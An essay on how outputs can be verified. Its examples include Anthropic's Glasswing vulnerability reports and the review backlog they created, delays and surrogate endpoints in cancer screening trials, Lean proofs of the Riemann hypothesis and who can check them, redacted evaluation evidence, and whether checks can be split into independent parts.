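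The project also allows a comparison between the model's own severity ratings and more expensive human review. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, gives results for 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from outside firms, found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved the rating. The maintainers who have to fix the flaws were more skeptical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity categories, and the maintainers put 51.3% there.

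By November, the reviewers had judged 94.2% of the findings they examined to be real. That rate doesn't cover the 83% of findings they had not examined. It also counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix, so the reports may be less useful to maintainers than the rate suggests.

Repairs have fallen far behind discoveries, though the size of the gap depends on which repairs are counted. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 11,813 new findings between early September and early November, but only 15 new fixes. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, used the stricter of Anthropic's two counts, the flaws marked "fixed" in a public ledger. Anthropic's dashboard also includes flaws that maintainers patched without replying to the report. That count rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period,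 or one new patch for every 57 new findings. The gap overstates the shortage of checking because some of it comes from the work of writing patches. The share of findings that no outside firm has reviewed is a better measure of that shortage.

Christiano argued that a security flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. Confirming a flaw may still take far less effort than a human search for it, but judging by the Glasswing figures, it can now take more human time than an AI search does.

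One response is to have someone else do the checking. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request reports and sort through them themselves, which reduces Anthropic's work on each report but leaves more for volunteers. It has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them. Of 34 reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck.

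Another response is to report fewer flaws and check each one first. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search and reports a flaw only after a second check, with evidence the maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick has an interest in showing that its method works, and it admits the extra checking limits how many flaws it can report.

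Mathematicians have a similar queue, even though Lean checks their logic automatically. When Anthropic published its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the Mathlib library had around 3,000 open submissions, more than 600 of them awaiting review. The library doesn't accept reviews by AI, and its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code because most of what they receive is poor. For now, none of the proof's 13 million lines can go into the library.

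## How long the verdict takes

Submissions to Mathlib are waiting because reviewers are scarce, and more reviewers would shorten the queue. But more reviewers could not establish today whether a forecast about 2036 is right. A verdict can take a long time even when the check itself takes almost no work.

| | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Running a program on test inputs | Calling an emergency panel of experts |
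| Slow | Waiting to see whether a ten-year forecast comes true | Counting deaths in a medical trial |

How long a verdict takes is separate from how much work or money it takes. A ten-year forecast may take one minute to check, but only after the ten years have passed. If a crack appears in a bridge, a city might pay a dozen engineers to decide by morning whether to close it, which is expensive but fast. The US National Lung Screening Trial was both expensive and slow. It enrolled over 50,000 people and followed them for more than seven years, according to *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*.

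### Five million rounds or two

When a producer learns by trying, getting a verdict and trying again, each round takes at least as long as the check. In ten years, a one-minute check allows about 5.3 million rounds, while a five-year check allows two. Running 1,000 five-year checks in parallel gives many more verdicts, but still only two rounds.

Running more checks at once can make up for some of the rounds lost to a slow verdict. Suppose an engineer has 1,024 thicknesses of paint and wants the thinnest one that keeps steel from rusting for five years. The thickest is sure to work, and each check shows only whether one thickness is enough. If the engineer tests one thickness at a time and halves the range after each result, the search takes 10 checks and 50 years. Testing 31 evenly spaced thicknesses at once narrows the range to 32, and testing another 31 finds the thinnest that works, which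 takes 62 checks and 10 years in total. Testing everything at once takes five years but 1,023 checks.

This works only because the engineer can list all the options beforehand. A drug company can't start fixing a drug that damages the liver until a trial reveals the problem, however many other drugs it tests at the same time.

### What changes during the wait

A long wait gives other causes time to affect the outcome. If employment is higher five years after a government reforms its job centres, the reform may have worked, or the economy may have recovered. Trials deal with most of this problem by randomly assigning people to a group that gets the treatment or a control group that doesn't, since a recovery would affect both.

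But the control group can also change. In a large American trial of prostate cancer screening, over 80% of the control group had the screening test anyway. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* (Webb, Berg and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a possible reason the trial found no reduction in deaths.

An output may also be out of date by the time the verdict on it arrives. Sasieni, Swanton and Neal (2025), in *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial*, list five cancer screening studies that each took at least 15 years to publish the effect on deaths. They point out that the disappointing trials of chest X-rays for lung cancer are not evidence about the low-dose CT scans that came later. Most mammography trials also predate today's treatments, so finding breast cancer early probably saves a different number of lives now.

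### Delay that money can shorten

Some delays come from a shortage of people or machines. A company can run its software tests on 100 computers instead of one, and Anthropic could pay more security firms to review its backlog of possible flaws. Other delays come from the process itself, such as the time a tumour takes to grow or a bridge takes to age.

Enrolling more people shortens only some of the delays in medical trials. A trial that needs a certain number of deaths for a reliable comparison will reach that number sooner with more participants. But as Sasieni and colleagues explain, most people who die of cancer in the first year of a screening trial already had advanced cancer when they joined, so screening came too late to help them. A huge trial that stopped after a year would measure the effect of screening very precisely, but only over a period in which screening could do little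 good.

An early verdict might point the wrong way. In a trial in Mumbai, health workers screened women for breast cancer by examining their breasts by hand. *Effect of screening by clinical breast examination on breast cancer incidence* reports that the screened group had more breast cancer deaths than the control group in the early years. This excess lasted about six years among women aged 50 and over and about 14 years among younger women. After 20 years, the screened group had 15% fewer breast cancer deaths overall, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Among the older women, the reduction was 29% and significant, though the researchers had not planned to analyse that group separately.

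### Measuring something that happens sooner

When people can't wait for the outcome they care about, they often measure something that happens earlier and should predict it. Medical researchers call this a *surrogate*. Using a surrogate gives a faster verdict but reduces coverage, because the specification now describes something other than what people want. In cancer screening, a common surrogate for deaths is the number of cancers that doctors find only at a late stage.

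*Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* (Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of screening on late-stage cancer with its effect on deaths in 57 trials. The correlation between the two effects was 0.69 overall, 0.91 for lung cancer, 0.79 for breast cancer and 0.58 for bowel cancer. Even a perfect surrogate would have a correlation below 1, because chance affects both measures in every trial.

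Two of the trials, both of liver cancer screening in China, show how badly a surrogate can mislead. Screening cut late-stage cancer by 47% in the Shanghai trial and 46% in the Qidong trial. Deaths from liver cancer fell by 37% in Shanghai but did not fall in Qidong.

Webb and colleagues point out that showing a surrogate works takes several trials that measured both the surrogate and deaths, and by the time those trials are complete, there is little need for the surrogate. The result also may not carry over to a new screening method. For example, some blood tests detect DNA that tumours shed, and aggressive tumours shed more of it. Such a test might find cancers early that would still be fatal, which would reduce late-stage cancers without reducing deaths. Sasieni and colleagues' trial of a blood test for many cancers uses late-stage cancer as its main measure but will also report deaths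 two years later.

In a British trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties, an early prediction can be compared with the eventual result. Moss, Waller and colleagues (2005), in *Randomised controlled trial of mammographic screening in women from age 40*, used the size, spread and appearance of 1,287 cancers to predict that screening would reduce breast cancer deaths by 10% to 11% within ten years of joining the trial. According to Narod (2021), in *Countercurrents*, the reduction over the first ten years was 25%. Death rates from breast cancer did not differ between the groups after that, so the reduction over the whole follow-up of about 25 years was 12%, which was not statistically significant. The prediction was in the right direction but less than half the observed size at ten years, although the margins of error overlap.

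Narod, who is sceptical of mammography, contrasts this with an older Swedish trial in which most of the benefit came after the first ten years. If both results are right, no single waiting time is long enough for every trial.

### Two weeks and two months at Netflix

Online companies have the same problem on a shorter timescale. They want people to keep using their products for years, but usually test a change on some of their users for a few weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collects the experience of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. They mostly agreed that a change with good early effects rarely turns out to be harmful. In a review of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases.

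The Netflix comparison is reassuring about the first two months but can't detect effects that take longer to appear. Facebook once turned off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. A month later those users were more active than others by most measures, but two years later they were less active.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind a common way of predicting long-term results from short-term ones. The relationship between the two must be the same with and without the change being tested, and the same in the new experiment as in the older data. Clickbait probably breaks the first assumption, because a click on a misleading headline is a weaker sign that someone will come back than a click on a good article. A system that optimizes for early clicks will tend to find changes that raise clicks in this way, so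 clicks may predict return visits less reliably once they are the target.

### A Swedish trial of AI in mammography

The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each one. In the other group, an AI program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results, which came out in three stages.

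| Measure | With AI | Standard | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading workload | 44% lower | | Does it find as many cancers? |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Would the extra cancers have done any harm? |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Do fewer women die? |
| Breast cancer deaths | Not measured | Not measured | |

The interim analysis of the first 80,033 women showed a clear saving in workload. It also found more cancers in the AI group, 6.1 per 1,000 compared with 5.1, but the difference didn't quite reach statistical significance until the full trial.

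Counting the cancers that appeared between screenings took longer, because the interval had to pass first. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reported 12% fewer of these cancers in the AI group. That difference could easily be chance, but the result was good enough to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

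Together, the second and third rows of the table show how much is still unknown. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If all of those would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, cancers between screenings would have fallen by the same amount. They fell by 0.2 per 1,000, or about 0.6 at the most favourable end of the confidence interval. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at the next screening or later, or never. Finding a cancer early may save a life, but finding one that would never have caused trouble leads to needless treatment, a problem called *overdiagnosis*.

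*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the optimistic view that the extra cancers are a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, since a small cancer might have stayed harmless. For this reason, Webb and colleagues advise against judging screening by the number of early-stage cancers it finds.

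Only a count of deaths could settle the question, and that would take much longer. Day, Williams and Khaw (1989), in *Breast cancer screening programmes*, expected the full effect of breast screening on deaths to take ten years or more to emerge. They proposed a series of earlier targets, including cancers found at the first screening, cancers between screenings and advanced cancers. MASAI has followed part of that sequence. A trial that measured deaths might also have to be larger. The British trial of women in their forties aimed for 195,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting a 20% reduction in deaths. MASAI compared two ways of reading mammograms rather than screening with no screening, so any difference in deaths is likely to be smaller.

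The AI program has changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. The two were about equal on cancers that appeared between screenings, at 44.5% and 45.0%. A verdict on deaths ten years from now would be about a program that hospitals had probably stopped using.

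### Learning from slow or misleading feedback

Delay also affects how much to trust an expert's intuition. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment *kind* if its feedback reliably shows people whether they were right, and *wicked* if the feedback is missing or misleading. Hogarth's best-known example is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who seemed able to spot typhoid before any symptoms appeared. The physician felt each patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made the diagnoses come true regardless of skill.

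Slow feedback is often misleading because the decision itself affects the outcome. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* gives the example of coaches choosing young athletes. Those they select get training, funding and matches, while those they reject often lose the chance to show what they could have done. Years later the selected athletes are better, which makes the coaches look like good judges even if they chose at random.

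In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, who documented the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied experts whose intuition works, published a joint paper on when to trust intuition. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* (Wilson and Kiely, 2023) summarises the two conditions from that paper. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with timely feedback, to learn them. Kahneman and Klein thought firefighting and medicine largely meet these conditions.

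Delay can prevent the second condition from being met even when the first is. An anaesthetist who gives the wrong dose usually finds out within minutes. A radiologist who misses a small tumour may hear about it two years later or not at all, although tumours are no less regular than the effects of anaesthetics. Someone who designs pension reforms may see the results of only one or two in a career.

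Wilson and Kiely put political forecasting among the activities with no reliable patterns to learn. Philip Tetlock's early research supports this. He collected nearly 30,000 predictions from 284 experts over 20 years and found that they often did no better than simple statistical rules or random guesses. But in a tournament that began in 2011, a team of amateurs organised by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers became more accurate over four years. The tournament's questions, such as whether North Korea would launch a multistage missile before 10 May 2014, had fixed deadlines. The two studies used different people and questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that politics has some learnable patterns when the verdicts come soon enough.

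Laboratory experiments can isolate the timing of feedback better. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, had students sort rectangles of dots into two categories over 600 attempts. Some students were told whether they were right after each attempt, and others only after every six. When the categories differed only in the size of the rectangle, the delay made almost no difference to final accuracy (85% with immediate feedback, 84% with deferred). When students had to combine size with the density of the dots, deferring feedback lowered accuracy from 82% to 71%. These figures exclude 11 students who never learned the task. Eight of them had the harder task with deferred feedback, so the real harm was probably greater.

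The deferred feedback gave all the signals for right answers first and then all those for wrong ones, so students faced a delay and also could not tell which answer each signal belonged to. This makes the experiment a fair model of policy, where a government that made six changes may learn only that four of them worked. But the delays lasted seconds, and the size of the effect depended on the shapes students had to sort, so the percentages do not apply directly to delays of years.

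Fast, accurate feedback doesn't guarantee good judgement. In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, giving trainee doctors the correct diagnosis after each difficult case did not make their confidence match their accuracy any better, and it made them less confident about cases they had diagnosed correctly.

### When the verdict comes too late

Some decisions have to be made before a verdict is available. A government that must set its pension contributions this year can't use the verdict on a forecast for 2050, and a developer can't train a model on a result that arrives after the model has been replaced.

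Waiting for a verdict can also do harm. Two trials showed in 1996 that testing for hidden blood in stools reduces deaths from bowel cancer, but Britain's national programme didn't begin until 2006. Sasieni and colleagues estimate that starting ten years earlier would have avoided some 20,000 deaths. This delay came after the verdict, but when a screening test works, waiting for the verdict also leads to deaths that earlier screening would have prevented.

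A claim that has not yet been verified may be no more useful than an unverifiable one to someone who has to decide today. The philosopher A. J. Ayer illustrated the difference between the two in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) with the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the Moon. Nobody could check it then, but everyone knew what observation would settle it, and a Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959. Knowing that an answer was possible would not have helped a map-maker in 1936.

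The difference matters more if the decision can change later. A health service that expects a result in ten years can start with a small programme, collect the data and stop if deaths don't fall. A forecaster who expects a score has a reason to be careful, though a weak one if the score will come after they retire. The eventual verdict can also show whether an early surrogate was reliable, which helps with similar decisions later.

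These advantages depend on someone preparing for the check. If a minister promises that a reform will make pensions "sustainable" and nobody records what that means or by when, people will still be arguing in 2050 about whether it worked, even with all the data available.

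## Who is able to run the check

Some people can check a claim that others have to take on trust. When a city's engineer declares a cracked bridge safe, a resident may be unable to confirm it for any of three reasons.

- Expertise: few people can judge the output. The city may publish the sensor readings, but most residents can't interpret them.
- Access: someone withholds the data, the model or the equipment. A resident who is a bridge engineer still can't check readings that the city keeps secret.
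- Trust: a third party must take the checker's word. If the city shows the readings to one outside engineer, everyone else learns only what that engineer reports.

Removing one barrier to checking can leave others in place. Publishing an engineer's readings helps other engineers check the verdict, but most residents still depend on an expert. Hiring a second engineer makes a false verdict less likely without enabling residents to check it themselves.

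Cryptographers call a check *publicly verifiable* if anyone can run it using only public information. A digital signature is the standard example. The signer publishes a public key that anyone can use to confirm that a signature belongs to a message, but making the signature requires the matching private key, which the signer keeps.

A message authentication code uses a single secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver recomputes the tag to see whether it matches. Only someone with the key can run this check. Even if the receiver gives a judge the key, the tag can't show that the sender wrote the message, because the receiver could have made the same tag.

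Interactive proofs can have the same limitation. In the example of the two networks of dots and lines, twenty correct answers convince the verifier, who knows that the choice of network was secret each time. A bystander who reads the transcript can follow every step but can't rule out that the verifier told the prover the choices in advance.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguished *search goods*, which a buyer can judge before paying, from *experience goods*, which a buyer can judge only by using them. The cut of a coat is a search quality, and the taste of tinned fish is an experience quality. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added *credence* qualities, which a buyer can't readily judge even after use.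 One example is the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased.

The buyer of an experience good can eventually judge it, but a patient whose appendix has been removed can't learn by waiting whether the operation was necessary. A pathologist could examine the appendix, but the patient would then have to trust the pathologist.

Sellers can take advantage of buyers who can't check. Balafoutas and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, sent researchers on taxi rides in Athens. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city. Passengers who seemed not to know the local fares were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. Every passenger could see the road and the meter, so the ride was a credence good (one whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterward) only for those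 who didn't know the city or its fares.

Someone who can run Lean and read the theorem can judge a formal proof's validity before relying on it. For everyone else the proof is a credence good, meaning that they can't judge its quality even after using it.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 21 November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody had read the whole argument. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a day earlier. It consisted of a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, written with Claude, with about 17 million lines and no comments.

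The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, every input at which the function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. If true, it would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

In the note, Alpöge also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages that he had chosen not to publish. The figure was reported around the world. *« C’était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that three days later he apologised and said it had been a joke. Volunteers counted the lines of code, which anyone could do, but no outsider could check the number of pages.

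According to 科学网's *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, the communities had settled four questions.

| Question | How they settled it | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts read Mathlib's definition | People who know number theory and can read Lean |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | Anyone with enough computing power |
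| Does the code prove that statement? | Two tools compared the statements | Anyone who can run the tools |
| Does the proof rely on a bug in the checker? | Several independent checkers examined it | Anyone can run the checkers, but few can inspect them |

Answering the question about the statement took the most mathematical knowledge, but experts had already done most of that work. Loeffler and Stoll published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit the proof. The definition in Mathlib covers every zero except the negative even numbers and 1. It excludes 1 because mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined there, while Lean gives it a value everywhere. Checking these details takes some training, but the statement is short.

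Volunteers also combined the proof with earlier Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the hypothesis but takes less training to read. It states that for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the divisors of *n* add up to less than *e*^γ × *n* × log log *n*, where *e*^γ is about 1.781 and the logarithms are natural. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,880. Someone who doesn't know the zeta function can understand this statement, though they might have to trust a number theorist that it is equivalent to the hypothesis.

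Compiling a Lean proof takes no mathematical knowledge. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged a complete build with no errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. One independent checker, nanoda, then accepted the full exported proof in less than 28 minutes.

Code can compile and still prove something other than the hypothesis, for instance if its author quietly redefined the zeta function. The communities therefore wrote a separate file that stated the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Sutherland also found that the copy of Mathlib used in the build was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

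Anyone can run several proof checkers and see whether they agree, but judging whether a checker is itself sound takes a specialist in logic and software. That judgment matters because people have found flaws in Lean's kernel. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection, so users can at least choose among programs by different people.

The communities declared their confidence before all the runs had finished. Maier notes that on the morning of 22 November, Lean's official kernel had accepted all the files one by one but was still checking the exported proof. The announcement also covered only the Riemann hypothesis, while the code proves four further theorems that extend it to a family of related functions called Dirichlet *L*-functions.

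Rubinstein, an outside mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked all five and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that every check passed. Rubinstein also provides the scripts. Both Rubinstein and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company whose model helped find the proof, but anyone who doubts the results can run the same programs without it.

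A shorter proof soon removed the computing barrier. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. In Rubinstein's test, comparator and six kernels accepted it after five hours.

Public verifiability doesn't guarantee that anyone will run the check. If 20 people can check a paper and each has a 5% chance of doing so, there is a 36% chance that none of them will. Famous problems attract many checkers, but OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once in October 2026, and only about 45% came with Lean code. A month later, Xena noted that nobody had systematically tested whether that code proved what the papers claimed.

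When a paper has no Lean code, very few people may be able to check it. In *Mathslopapocalypse*, Grossman (2026) recalls asking a specialist in an obscure branch of mathematics how many people could understand her work, and the specialist guessed 20 or 30 in the world.

### The Yang–Mills committee

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that a quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, withheld the material while they examined it. They had no accepted statement of the problem to start from, whereas Mathlib had one for the Riemann hypothesis.

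Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that in early November they were still checking that the proof's definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a problem that a proof checker doesn't test for.

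Until the committee released the Lean proof, everyone else had to trust its account of the proof. Douglas and colleagues defended a short delay because readers could then receive the proof with an explanation of what it did and did not establish. This is a good reason, since most readers would not have noticed that the theorem was too weak. But the committee accepted that a group applying a policy of delaying release shouldn't also set it. On 25 November it released everything it still held, marking each item as unassessed. Outsiders could then run Lean, though few could repeat the committee's judgement about the theorem's statement.

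### Evidence that readers never see

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* face a more lasting access barrier. The report used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up.

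Readers can therefore see METR's conclusion but can't redo the estimate. They have some evidence of METR's independence, because it publicly said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But an honest evaluator can still misjudge the evidence, and a reader who can't see that evidence is unlikely to notice.

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a partial remedy from cryptography that lets people verify a claim about secret data without seeing the data. For example, a company could publish a sealed digital record of its test results and prove that the sealed scores average 80%. Anyone could check the proof, but they would still have to trust that the company had sealed genuine scores. The method also works only for claims that a program can compute, whereas METR's estimate also required judgement about what the evidence meant.

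When an output is easy to check, it matters much less that the system that produced it is secret. Some widely used US cryptography standards rest on elliptic curves, which their designers generated from numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to hide a weakness. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that an internal model had found their origin in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

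Outsiders could check the result without access to the model. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and described it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026). Each seed is 160 bits long, which allows about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values, so even someone who tried a trillion starting times would have almost no chance of matching one by luck. A match makes a hidden weakness much less plausible, though it can't prove that the agency never generated other seeds and discarded them.

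### Proofs that nobody can survey

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer that worked through well over a thousand cases. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued that mathematicians must be able to *survey* a proof, meaning read it through and check it in full. Nobody could do this with the computer's part, so he concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem was relying on the computer, much as a physicist relies on an instrument, and had changed the idea of what a proof is.

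Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon, who proves many theorems in the usual way and then starts announcing results whose proofs are too long to write down. The others trust Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in their arguments. Tymoczko thought we have much better evidence that computers are reliable, but that citing a computer is the same kind of appeal to authority.

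Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people check a proof, and that a derivation too long to read is still a proof. On this view, a computer is just another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980) that mathematics already relied on experience, since a mathematician who does a long calculation by hand also assumes that they calculate reliably.

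The replies seem stronger now than they did in 1980, because Alpöge's critics have a complete derivation they can test with rival programs, while Simon's colleagues had nothing to check. But the derivation is too long for a person to survey. Reading its 17 million lines at ten seconds each would take about 24 years of full-time work. The 76,000-line version would take a little over five weeks, although someone could read every line without understanding why the theorem is true.

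So far people know only the outline of the argument. It adapts Stepanov's method, which proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for certain curves. To count points, the method uses a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, there can be at most ten points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with a way to imitate one by chaining together many copies of an advanced construction called a theta lift, in the note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

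Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of the proof. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in more classical language, but it still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

### Is understanding part of verification?

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, argue that a certified answer isn't yet a solution. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can explain and reuse, and they think a real solution needs a proof that is both. They were writing about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, but their argument applies even more clearly to a proof released only as code. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the Navier–Stokes problem, also describes a proof as giving understanding as well as certainty. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*,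 argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain at least which steps are new.

But De Toffoli and Duede's distinction also gives a reason to treat understanding as a separate good. They note that an argument can convey a major insight without establishing that the result is true. If people can have either understanding or certainty without the other, then checking for one doesn't check for the other. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three new results by how well mathematicians have "digested" them. All three have Lean proofs. The Euler result also has a human-readable proof, the Navier–Stokes paper needs more work, and the Riemann proof is the least digested.

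Understanding is best treated as part of the standard a proof is meant to meet. Lean could verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the formal specification doesn't require the explanation that mathematicians also want. If a philosopher calls such a proof unverified and a Lean developer calls it verified, they may be using different standards.

A reader who understands a proof is more likely to notice that its theorem is badly stated. Checking a proof can also improve understanding when people do it themselves. In 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to "validate and clarify" a complicated new proof, according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Scholze later wrote that the project had taught him what made the argument work. Claude did the formalizing for Alpöge, so fewer people learned from it.

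Mathematicians can also check whether an argument is understood by seeing whether others can explain it, simplify it or use it to prove something new. Only specialists can run that check, and it is slow. 科学网 reports that the Clay Institute still lists the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved because its rules require formal publication, at least two years of scrutiny and wide acceptance.

### Is this only a matter of cost?

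Who can check an output may depend only on how much time and money each person would need to check it. Learning to read Lean takes months, a doctorate in number theory takes years, and a large computer costs money to rent. If an expert can check a report for $200, an outsider can check it for $200 plus the time and money needed to become an expert. The shortened Riemann proof fits this view well, because checking it takes less computing, which more people can afford.

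Treating the ability to run a check as a matter of cost is less convincing when someone withholds the evidence. Anthropic, for example, may refuse to show its redacted data to a rival at any price. Even if that refusal is counted as an infinite cost, it needs a different remedy. A grant can pay for training or computing, but opening a company's files requires its consent or a legal order.

More computation doesn't always let an outsider verify a claim. A judge who holds the secret key for a message authentication code can check the tag almost instantly, but still can't tell whether the sender or the receiver wrote the message, because both have the key. Similarly, a bystander with the transcript of an interactive proof may be unable to tell whether the exchange was genuine.

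A verdict is also easier to corrupt when fewer people can run the check. A builder who wants an unsafe bridge approved may need to bribe only the one engineer who has seen the readings. To hide an error that Lean's checkers can detect in published code, someone would have to stop everyone who might rerun the checkers. Two checks that each cost $200 can therefore deserve very different grades if anyone may run one but only the producer's staff may run the other.

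## Whether a check can be split into independent steps

A check is *decomposable* if people or programs can divide it into parts and check each part separately. For example, nobody could read all 17 million lines of the first Riemann proof, but Lean's kernel could accept its files one at a time. A check must meet three conditions to be decomposable.

- Small parts: each part takes little work to check.
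- Separate judgement: a checker can judge each part without examining the rest.
- Sufficiency: the verdict on the whole follows from the verdicts on the parts.

| What is being checked | Small parts | Separate judgement | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accounting ledger | Yes | Yes, except for duplicates | Only for what the ledger records |
| Security of a program | Yes | Partly | No |
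| Coherence of an essay | Yes | No | No |

A formal proof meets all three. A step may rely on an earlier theorem, but checking that step requires only the theorem's statement, not its proof.

An auditor can check each entry in a ledger against its receipt and then add up the entries. But two entries may cite the same receipt, and each will look correct when checked alone. If a clerk leaves out a debt, every recorded entry can be right while the accounts are wrong, so the auditor has to look for missing entries elsewhere, such as in bank statements.

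In security, checking each part of a program separately is often not sufficient to show that the whole is secure. Suppose one function confirms that a user may open a file, and another function opens it. Both work as described, but an attacker who swaps the file between the two steps can read something secret. Programmers can make the separate checks sufficient by writing down what each function may assume about the others and proving that these guarantees together rule out the attack, though the proof covers only the attacks they thought to describe.

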